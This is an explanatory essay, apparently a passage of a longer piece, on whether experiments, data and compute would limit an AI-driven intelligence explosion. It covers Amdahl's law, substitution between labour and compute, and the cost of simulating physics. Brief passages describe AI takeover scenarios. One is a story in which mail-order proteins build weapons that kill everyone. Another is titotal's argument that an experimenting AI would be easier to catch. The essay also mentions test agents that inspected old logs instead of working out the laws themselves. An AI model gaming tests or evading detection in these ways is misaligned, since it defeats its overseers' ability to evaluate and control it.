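# Would an intelligence explosion need to simulate the world or run experiments at scale? The limits that compute, data, people and money set on fast technological progress

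## What is an intelligence explosion, and why might experiments limit it?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

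The argument treats design as a kind of thinking, but Good expected that building the first machine would take more than thought. He wrote that its designers would have to proceed by "speculation, theory, and experiment", and he expected the experiments on his own theory of the brain to be laborious and expensive. Much of the present disagreement about the speed of an intelligence explosion is about experiments. AI may take over the thinking, but experiments also take time and need chips or laboratories.

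### Three feedback loops and their delays

Good described a single loop, in which better machines design still better ones. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, splits it into three. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the enhancements that developers add after training, while the chips stay the same. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though fine-tuning takes much less. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories makes better chips. Fitting the new technology into the factories and then producing a stock of chips takes many months. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip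 factories and also mine the raw materials. A new factory takes years to build.

These loops would probably start in that order, each adding to the ones before it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that software work is entirely virtual and that AI companies already use AI for parts of it, such as writing code and generating training data. If the software loop is enough by itself, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If progress also needs better chips, Davidson and his co-authors call it an AI-technology explosion, and if it needs more factories too, a full-stack explosion.

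A loop can also be too weak to accelerate progress. Progress speeds up only if doubling the input to research more than doubles the output; otherwise each doubling takes longer than the one before. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% for all three loops. Forethought calls these estimates very rough, and the estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

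Delays can greatly slow a feedback loop even when the return per cycle stays the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as a simple starting case, not as evidence about AI, but the same arithmetic applies to any feedback loop.

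### Self-improvement and progress elsewhere

Yudkowsky also warns against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general economic or technological speedup. Whether AI can improve itself quickly is a separate question from whether a very capable AI can then advance medicine, materials and energy quickly. How fast AI can improve its own software depends on experiments that run on chips, while progress in medicine or energy depends on experiments with cells, alloys, reactors and patients. A software intelligence explosion could happen in a few data centres within a year without shortening a five-year clinical trial. Ordinary AI, used in many more laboratories, could also speed up the search for drugs without an intelligence explosion. The two questions overlap in the chip industry, because better chips and new factories are physical technology, and an explosion that depends on them would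 face physical delays.

Popular scenarios tend to move from self-improvement to physical technology in a sentence or two. In a version that circulated in the 2000s, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails orders to peptide synthesis laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's paper contains a similar story, with laboratories that fill an order in 72 hours. In both stories the physical steps take a few days, and neither includes a failed experiment.

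### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against the courier story in *Thinkism* (2008). The title is his word for the belief that clever enough thinking can solve problems by itself. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He accepted that such an AI was possible and guessed that Google would build it, perhaps well before 2045, but he doubted how much it could discover by thinking alone. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and contemplating it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He added that experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

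The essay discusses three ways to learn something new but doesn't quite distinguish them. For example, researchers might want to know whether a new drug harms the liver.

- **Reasoning over existing data.** A chemist, or an AI, studies the records of similar compounds and infers the answer.
- **Simulation.** A computer predicts how the molecule would behave in liver cells, either from physical laws or from patterns in recorded examples, and the prediction stands in for observing the cells.
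- **Experiment.** Someone gives the drug to cells, animals or people and measures what happens. The result was not already implied by the data in hand.

The distinction between experiments and simulations is slightly less clear in AI research, where experiments also run on computers. Training a model to see whether a new algorithm works is still an experiment, because researchers observe how the algorithm actually performs. A simulation would predict the outcome without doing the training run.

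Kelly's argument is strongest against the idea that reasoning alone is enough for discovery. He was more guarded about simulation. He wrote that people will one day simulate cells and run the simulations fast, but must test them against real cells at the pace of real cells. He also granted that AI would speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly. So the essay refutes instant discovery, but it shows less than its tone suggests. Kelly doesn't estimate how many experiments a discovery needs, so readers can't judge from the essay whether AI would make science two times faster or a hundred times faster.

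A reply, *Think Twice* (2013), addresses that gap by asking how much data a thinker needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people now run them. On data, the essay points to discoveries that lay within reach for centuries. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came in 1783. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That is a conjecture, and balloons are an easy case, since anybody with cloth and a fire can test one in an afternoon. On speed, the essay names four remedies: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. It cites the Second World War, which brought radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years.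 The wartime record shows that money and people can speed up research a good deal, but not how much faster research could go once thinking is no longer scarce.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue that experiments would not hold back an explosion. They consider the factors that the futurist Anders Sandberg suggested might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself: economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. They concede that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but argue that nobody can tell in advance which ones. For example, an AI that needed to know how a silicon crystal grows might find a micro-experiment that gave the same information faster than growing one.

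Their main argument is that it would be an odd coincidence if today's research laboratories, which are short of good scientists, had also reached the greatest speed at which anyone can run experiments. Companies complain about the cost of researchers, not the slowness of nature. If the number of scientists doubled, some of them would invent faster methods.

This argument is persuasive about the present but proves little about a world with a thousand times as much thinking. Scientists may be the scarcer input now, but experiments could become scarcer once there are plenty of scientists. Loosemore and Goertzel seem to have seen this difficulty. They wrote that an AI a thousand times as intelligent as a human might well compress a thousand years of science and technology into one year, provided that slow physical experiments did not get in the way, but whether experiments would get in the way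 is the point in dispute.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering puts a number on Kelly's worry. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings less than people hope, because some of the work has to run in sequence. His paper, Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, gave rise to what engineers now call Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the original time goes to work that becomes S times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

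speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose a research project takes 12 months, 4 of thinking and 8 of experiments, one after the other, so f is 1/3. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the thinking to 0.4 months and the project to 8.4 months, a speedup of 1.43 times. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave 8 months of experiments, which limits the speedup to 1.5 times. Making the project ten times faster would require cutting the experiments from 8 months to 1.2, even if the thinking took no time.

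In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to science as a whole. He thinks powerful AI mainly relieves some of the bottlenecks, and that the others include building telescopes and factories, certifying aircraft as safe, and peer-reviewing research.

The law holds only if the rest of the work stays unchanged. Computer scientists have found that people who get more processors often run bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, researchers with unlimited thinking time would not plan the same 8 months of experiments. If better planning made half of those experiments unnecessary, the project would take 4 months and the speedup would be 3. Forethought makes a related argument that the feedback loops need not move at the pace of their slowest part, because AI that has improved through the quick parts can then work on shortening the slow ones.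 The speedup therefore depends on how readily thinking can replace experiments.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe such replacement with a production function of constant elasticity:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Davidson applies it to AI research in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* There, L is cognitive labour (the thinking part of research, done by people or AI), K is computing capacity (compute), and Y is the pace of software progress. In laboratory science, K would stand for equipment and the staff who run it. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is below 1, which means ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

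This is because, with K fixed and ρ negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, and the labour term drops out of the bracket. The pace therefore cannot exceed [(1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), which equals (1−a)^(1/ρ) × K, however much thinking is done.

Amdahl's law is the special case ρ = −1, where the function becomes Y = 1 / (a/L + (1−a)/K). If K is 1, a is the fraction f, and L is the speedup S of the thinking, this is the same formula as Amdahl's law. For the 12-month project, a is 1/3, so the ceiling is again 1/(2/3), or 1.5.

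With a = 1/2 and both inputs starting at 1, the function gives these values for the pace of progress when only cognitive labour increases:

| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 16.7 | 95.8 | none |

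Small changes in ρ hardly affect the gain from a modest increase in labour, on the left of the table, but greatly affect the gain from a very large one, on the right. A tenfold increase in labour yields a two- to fourfold gain in every row, so we can't reliably predict the effect of very large increases from experience with modest ones. At ρ = −0.2, a value Davidson uses for illustration, the gain can't exceed 32-fold, and a thousandfold increase in labour achieves only a third of that.

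For AI research, the sign of ρ is disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that self-improvement fizzles out for lack of compute if labour and compute are complements, but that they could also be substitutes, because more labour can go into designing and selecting experiments more carefully. Five researchers from leading AI companies were asked to imagine 900 times as much cognitive labour, and they thought compute for experiments was a likely bottleneck, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

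A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has shifted by orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a bottleneck by now. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model and raised his estimate of ρ. He thought it was weaker if K counts experiments near the size of the largest current models rather than compute in general. The two measures differ because the same chips can run a great many small experiments but only a few at full scale.

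A million copies of an AI count as a million researchers in L only if someone can divide the work among them and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the means of doing this as a possible bottleneck of its own. The ceiling can also rise. It is a multiple of K, so doubling the chips or the laboratory capacity would double it, though building them would take months or years.

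## How much could a superintelligence learn from data that already exists?

A superintelligence would begin with everything that people have measured and written down. It could learn new things by reasoning over this data, without having to build equipment or wait for experimental results. How much it could learn depends on how much people have overlooked in the records.

### Three frames of a falling apple

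Yudkowsky made the boldest claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. They stop about a month and a half later, after 4,194,304 bits. The bits turn out to be one frame of a film from another universe, and the next frame arrives ten years later. By the third frame, physicists have a good but incomplete theory of how the other universe works. The fifth frame looks almost exactly as they expect.

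Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He thought it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

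He accepted that the available data limits how much can be learned. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. But he thought this limit was far above what people achieve.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the claim in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023). titotal took it to mean more than Yudkowsky's wording strictly says: that Newton's law of gravity would rank near the top after three frames, and that general relativity would look fairly likely after one picture of an apple and one of grass. An AI might also write down the right equations while playing with mathematics, but titotal didn't count that as deducing them.

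The first few frames reveal a good deal. If the apple turns slightly between two images, patches near its centre shift more than those near its edge, and some vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. That is enough to guess that the red thing is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows whether its speed is changing. After that, the amount of new information in each frame falls quickly, and frame 21 contains little that the first 20 didn't.

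None of this shows that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. By Newton's law, two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart pull on each other with about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which in ten seconds would move each of them about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. More footage wouldn't solve the problem, because neighbouring apples also change the airflow between them, which could draw them together. To measure the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

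Plenty of other laws fit the frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might accelerate by themselves unless something stops them, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's law requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. A reasoner who prefers simple explanations would rank Newton's law low and general relativity lower still. titotal then revealed that the post's pictures of an apple and grass came from computer graphics whose code included neither theory of gravity.

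The rival spaceship explanation resembles the thought that started Einstein towards general relativity, that a physicist in a closed lift couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. An imaginative reasoner might therefore get from an apple to something like Einstein's starting point. That supports Yudkowsky's cautious wording, that the theory would be under consideration, but the frames would give the AI no reason to favour general relativity.

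### Short laws and long images

Some readers of titotal's post defended the claim by comparing the length of the laws of physics with the length of the data. Yudkowsky's standard of ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and roughly halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. The basic laws of physics would fit into a short program, while a three-megabyte photograph contains 24 million bits. If more complicated laws explained even a small part of the photograph better, they could save more bits in describing it than they added to the program. A real photograph also contains much besides the apple that real physics caused, such as shadows and the colour fringes that a lens produces.

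To produce the pixels, the program must specify not only the laws of physics but also where the camera stands, what the apple is made of, how the lens and sensor work and how the file stores colours. That description takes up most of the program's length, and it is needed whichever theory of gravity is true. The comparison therefore depends on how many bits general relativity saves when everything else stays the same. For footage of an apple it saves practically none, and the shortest program would probably contain neither theory, only a constant downward acceleration.

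Missing background details cause a similar problem. titotal points out that an AI might notice that red and blue light bend differently but still not know the temperature of the light's source, the density of the grass, or what holds the blades upright. Each unknown could explain a small discrepancy that might otherwise have counted against a theory.

### When two theories predict the same thing

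Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the limit exact. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)].

The left side is the odds after seeing the data. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. If they are equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A better thinker can work out predictions more accurately, come up with hypotheses that others missed and choose better starting odds, but it can't use data to tell two hypotheses apart if both make those data equally probable.

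For the apple, the ratio is 1 to many decimal places. Near the ground, the corrections that general relativity makes to Newton's law are of order GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. In metres and seconds,

GM/(Rc²) ≈ (4.0 × 10¹⁴) / (6.4 × 10⁶ × 9.0 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 7 parts in 10 billion. If the apple falls one metre and the fall fills 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre. The correction comes to 0.7 nanometres, less than a millionth of a pixel.

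Thought can still make progress when the existing data fit two theories equally well. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths, and found no sign of the motion. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to cancel the signal. Einstein's special relativity (1905) explained the same result without an ether. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the two theories, but Einstein's was simpler and led him to general relativity, which makes predictions that Newton's theory doesn't.

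A theory's starting odds also depend on earlier experiments. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) reconstructs how general relativity would have looked to someone who judged theories by how well they fit established physics. It would have looked very unlikely given the physics of 1900, but better than Newton's law of gravity once special relativity was established. In Newton's law, gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light.

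Physicists now have a similar problem with quantum gravity, the attempt to unite general relativity with quantum theory. String theory and loop quantum gravity are both candidates, and no experiment yet favours either, as a theoretical physicist explains in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). AI can add more candidates. In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal after working extensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). His model covers gravity in empty space and reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Reactions were mixed, and the critic Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the mathematics is sound, matching a formula that physicists already accept won't distinguish the proposal from rivals that yield the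 same formula.

### What Einstein had to work with

The best historical argument that people underuse their data also concerns general relativity. It appears in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington used a solar eclipse in 1919 to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. The result agreed with Einstein. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait delayed nothing, because the theory had already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Scientists discounted that success because the data were old. Yudkowsky and Soares think only a civilisation prone to hindsight bias and cheating needs a rule that discounts old data.

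Einstein predicted a deflection in 1911, eight years before the 1919 eclipse, but his figure was only half the final value. He corrected it by developing the theory, which he completed in 1915, and not by looking at stars. If anything, that helps the supplement's case.

Bayes' rule also supports the supplement, since the formula doesn't depend on when anyone collected the data. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree; titotal gives 38, which was the estimate in 1859.) Astronomers had attributed this to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Suppose, for illustration, that such a planet could equally well have caused any shift up to 100 arcseconds, and that the measurement was accurate to within 1 arcsecond either way. The Vulcan hypothesis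 then gives the observed shift a probability of about 2%. General relativity gives it nearly 100%, with nothing adjusted to fit, so the likelihood ratio is about 50 in its favor.

That is strong evidence, although Einstein knew the number he had to reach. A theorist who knows the answer can keep trying versions of a theory until one fits, which is a good reason to give more weight to a successful prediction. A careful reasoner could allow for this and still use the old data.

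The data Einstein started from came from generations of deliberate measurement. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists them: the Michelson–Morley result, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, the way bodies fall, and Mercury's orbit. Michelson and Morley mounted their apparatus on a stone slab floating in liquid mercury. Loránd Eötvös had checked to high precision that gravity accelerates different materials equally. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit grows by only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, so astronomers noticed it only because they had followed the planet through hundreds of orbits.

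Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity makes the theory look more like pure thought than it was. It has no references and almost entirely omits a decade of experiments on the ether, as *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) notes. But Josef Sauter, who worked with Einstein at the patent office in Bern, connected Einstein's account of relativity directly with the Michelson–Morley result in testimony that *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) examines.

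So the supplement is right that Einstein got more out of the record than his contemporaries did. A superintelligence might have done it in a week, but it would have needed the experimental record as it stood around 1910. In 1850 it could have thought of curved space, but Michelson, Morley and Eötvös had not yet done their experiments and nobody had found the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In Yudkowsky's story, too, people don't fully work out the other universe's physics from the frames. They later learn from the aliens' physics papers, which report the aliens' experiments.

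When existing data isn't enough to tell which hypothesis is right, a designer can sometimes proceed without knowing. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building a device that works under any of the ten best guesses. They cite GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works when there are few alternatives and the device can accommodate them all, so it wouldn't help with a drug that may or may not damage the liver.

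### Asking a model to rediscover relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of how much an AI can learn from old data. The AI would learn from all human information up to 1911 and then try to invent general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he called this the "Einstein test" and said that current systems don't generate hypotheses of that calibre.

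One of his own researchers, Zahavy (2026), argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models will fail it, because Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by finding patterns. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce in Newton's physics, and would have explained Mercury's orbit by adding a planet, according to The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. His argument is about how present models learn, so it doesn't rule out a different kind of reasoner finding the theory in the same data.

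AI's best-known successes in science have also been predictions rather than theories. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, are very accurate but offer no theory. Their table of discoveries has only a question mark in the space for new mathematical frameworks found by AI.

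The Einstein test is hard to run because today's models were trained on text about relativity. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which reviews models with historical knowledge limits. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) indicates how much hindsight can improve a model's answers. The experimenters gave a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) pairs of rival explanations, three from the history of science and two invented as controls, and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. With the real names left in, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. With every name replaced, it was right in 48%, no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model still picked every time because the theory's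 algebra is recognisable under any names.

A fair test therefore needs a model that has read only old texts, and several now exist:

| Model | Latest texts | Parameters | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | before 1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion |
| Talkie | before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

According to the description published with *GPT-1905*, the model learned Lorentz's electron theory but was not exposed to special relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) credits another model, Talkie, to Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. Talkie's training text runs to 1930, too late to test whether it could rediscover relativity, but researchers could ask it for discoveries made after that year. Its makers used conventional software to transcribe scanned pages because modern AI transcription tools can insert present-day facts into old documents.

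Such leaks could ruin the test, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to look for them. The researchers tested their model on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how probable the model rated each one. Without leaks, the model should rate descriptions of events after its cut-off date as less probable, and broadly it did. They also checked whether the model could recall later events, which would mean that modern text had got into the training data.

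If one of these models failed to find relativity, that would be little evidence about what the old data contain, because the model may be too weak. GPT-1905, for example, is small and was trained on less than a sixth as much text as Talkie. Success would be much more informative, but the test would still leave out part of the difficulty of research. The examiners could pick general relativity out of a hundred proposals because they already know the answer, which nobody can do with an open question.

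Testing AI in invented worlds avoids the problem of hindsight. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, puts AI agents into simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws and asks them to work out those laws. Unlike a model limited to old texts, these agents can interact with the world they are studying. In early runs, some agents that could see old logs tried to inspect previous attempts instead of working out the laws themselves.

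### Combining published findings

Most useful discoveries are less ambitious than relativity, and a few have come from combining findings from papers that no specialist had read together. Information scientists call this literature-based discovery. In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago noticed a link between two groups of papers that hardly cited each other. In one, researchers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. In the other, they reported thicker blood and more clumping in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these people, and in 1989 doctors published a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil helped those with the primary form to tolerate cold for longer, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease. Swanson formed a good hypothesis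 from existing papers, but it took a trial to find out which patients would benefit.

AI systems can do this kind of reading on a much larger scale. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues gave an AI system introductory material on how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It produced a hypothesis that matched findings they had not yet published. The group had already published part of the answer in 2023, when it reported that this DNA travels in particles with tails taken from viruses. The system still had to make the connection, and it did so far faster than the group had. But the researchers knew the hypothesis was right only because they had already done the experiments.

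## How much computing would it take to simulate the world from the laws of physics?

When existing data can't settle a question, a superintelligence could try to compute the answer. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms and molecules under the conditions in a laboratory, a factory or a human body. In principle, a computer could work out from those laws whether a drug harms liver cells. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how much computing the simulation needs, which can range from a second on a laptop to more than the universe could supply.

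### The whole universe

In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated the upper end of this range. He started from a theorem of quantum mechanics: a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Flipping a bit takes energy, and the less energy is available, the longer the flip takes. For the energy of the observable universe, Lloyd multiplied the density of matter, ρ, by c² and by a volume of roughly (ct)³, where c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe. Multiplying by t once more, for the time that has passed, gives

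operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

A similar calculation from entropy puts the memory at about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and radiation, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information. The second figure is provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. For comparison, Lloyd's deliberately high estimate of all the operations human-made computers had ever performed was about 10³¹.

These figures are both the most computing the universe could have done since it began and the least a quantum computer would need to simulate it, so a perfect simulation would use up the whole universe. A machine inside the universe would also have to simulate itself, including the simulation it was running, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) notes that leaving the computer out of the simulated universe removes this problem. More generally, David Wolpert proved in *On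 the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that nobody can build a computer that correctly predicts the future of every physical system before that future arrives.

Wolpert's theorem allows a computer to predict many systems, perhaps including a liver cell. Serious proposals are to simulate only the part of the world that matters, at the coarsest level of detail that still gives the right answer. Electrical engineers, for example, run quick, rough simulations while designing a circuit, then a slow, detailed simulation of its most critical parts before sending it to the factory.

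Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that the cells of one human body make or break between 10²⁰ and 10²² chemical bonds per second, and that all the world's digital processors together perform a number of logical operations per second in the same range. Both estimates are crude. If they are roughly right, simulating one person's chemistry in real time would require all those processors even if the simulator used only one operation for each bond made or broken, and existing methods use far more.

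### Why exact chemistry is out of reach

How molecules behave depends on their electrons, which obey the Schrödinger equation. This equation is very hard to solve for more than a few electrons because every electron repels every other. A complete quantum description has to assign a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of the electrons, rather than just list where each one is.

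N particles that can each be in two states have 2^N possible arrangements, and describing their quantum state takes one complex number, called an amplitude, for each arrangement. Each extra particle therefore doubles the number of amplitudes. For 50 particles there are 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which at 16 bytes each fill 18 petabytes of memory, an amount the largest data centres could manage. A system of 300 particles has 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of bits that all the matter in the universe could hold by Lloyd's estimate.

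Real electrons are harder to simulate, since each can be in many places. titotal, the computational physicist who analysed the falling apple, gives the example of table salt, whose crystal has 28 electrons in its smallest repeating unit. Even a very coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, gives each electron 1,000 possible positions, so the full description needs 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ amplitudes.

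Chemists and physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which replaces the huge list of amplitudes with the density of electrons at each point in space. This makes the problem manageable, but nobody knows the exact form of the term that describes how the electrons interact. The simplest version, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly. A more accurate method, GW, calculates the interactions in more detail and takes much longer.

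titotal compared the two on the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. The cost of LDA grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of GW with the fourth power. Suppose a 128-core computer needs one minute for 100 electrons with LDA. Ignoring other differences between the methods, the times are:

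| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These costs grow far more slowly than 2^N, but they still become impractical at a size that is tiny by the standards of biology.

The answers also contain errors large enough to matter. LDA often gives less than half the true band gap. In a 2006 comparison, the best version of GW was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, which is one of the simplest crystals. Methods have improved since then, but in 2023 titotal still thought no computationally practical method could guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material.

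Inaccurate simulations can still save a lot of laboratory work. If a company has thousands of candidate materials, a rough calculation can discard 90% of them, and a slower one can narrow down the rest. An error of 10% does little harm, because the calculation only has to pick out promising candidates. The laboratory still has to make and test the last few.

titotal applied the same reasoning to a later version of Yudkowsky's story about mail-order proteins, in which the proteins form microscopic factories and the factories make weapons that kill everyone. The proteins, the factories and the weapons would all have to work within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. titotal put the chance that at least one step is beyond practical computation at above 99%. The figure rests on what titotal calls guesses and impressions about each step, and it applies to a plan that leaves very little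 room for error. An AI that could run experiments would not need such accurate predictions, though titotal argued that it would then take longer, make more mistakes and be easier to catch.

### What quantum computers could change

An ordinary computer needs 2^N numbers to represent N two-state particles, but a quantum computer needs only about N quantum bits, or qubits, because it holds the amplitudes in its own physical state. Lloyd and Reilly write that a quantum computer could, in principle, accurately and efficiently simulate any quantum system of limited volume and energy. "Efficiently" here means that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the system's size. It still grows in proportion to the length of time simulated.

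A large quantum computer could help chemistry a great deal. Researchers looking for better fertiliser catalysts and room-temperature superconductors still rely heavily on trying one substance after another, partly because the quantum effects are so hard to calculate. Such a computer could predict how some of these substances behave.

But quantum computers offer big speedups only for problems with a suitable structure, and computer scientists don't expect them to solve the hardest search problems efficiently. They also have to start from a correct description of the system being simulated. Simulating an hour in the life of a cell would still take an enormous number of operations, one after another.

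Quantum computers are also still too small. One standard test case is the metal cluster in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Simulating it would take more than a thousand error-corrected qubits, according to published estimates. IBM plans to build a machine with 200 of them by 2029.

### One bacterium, atom by atom

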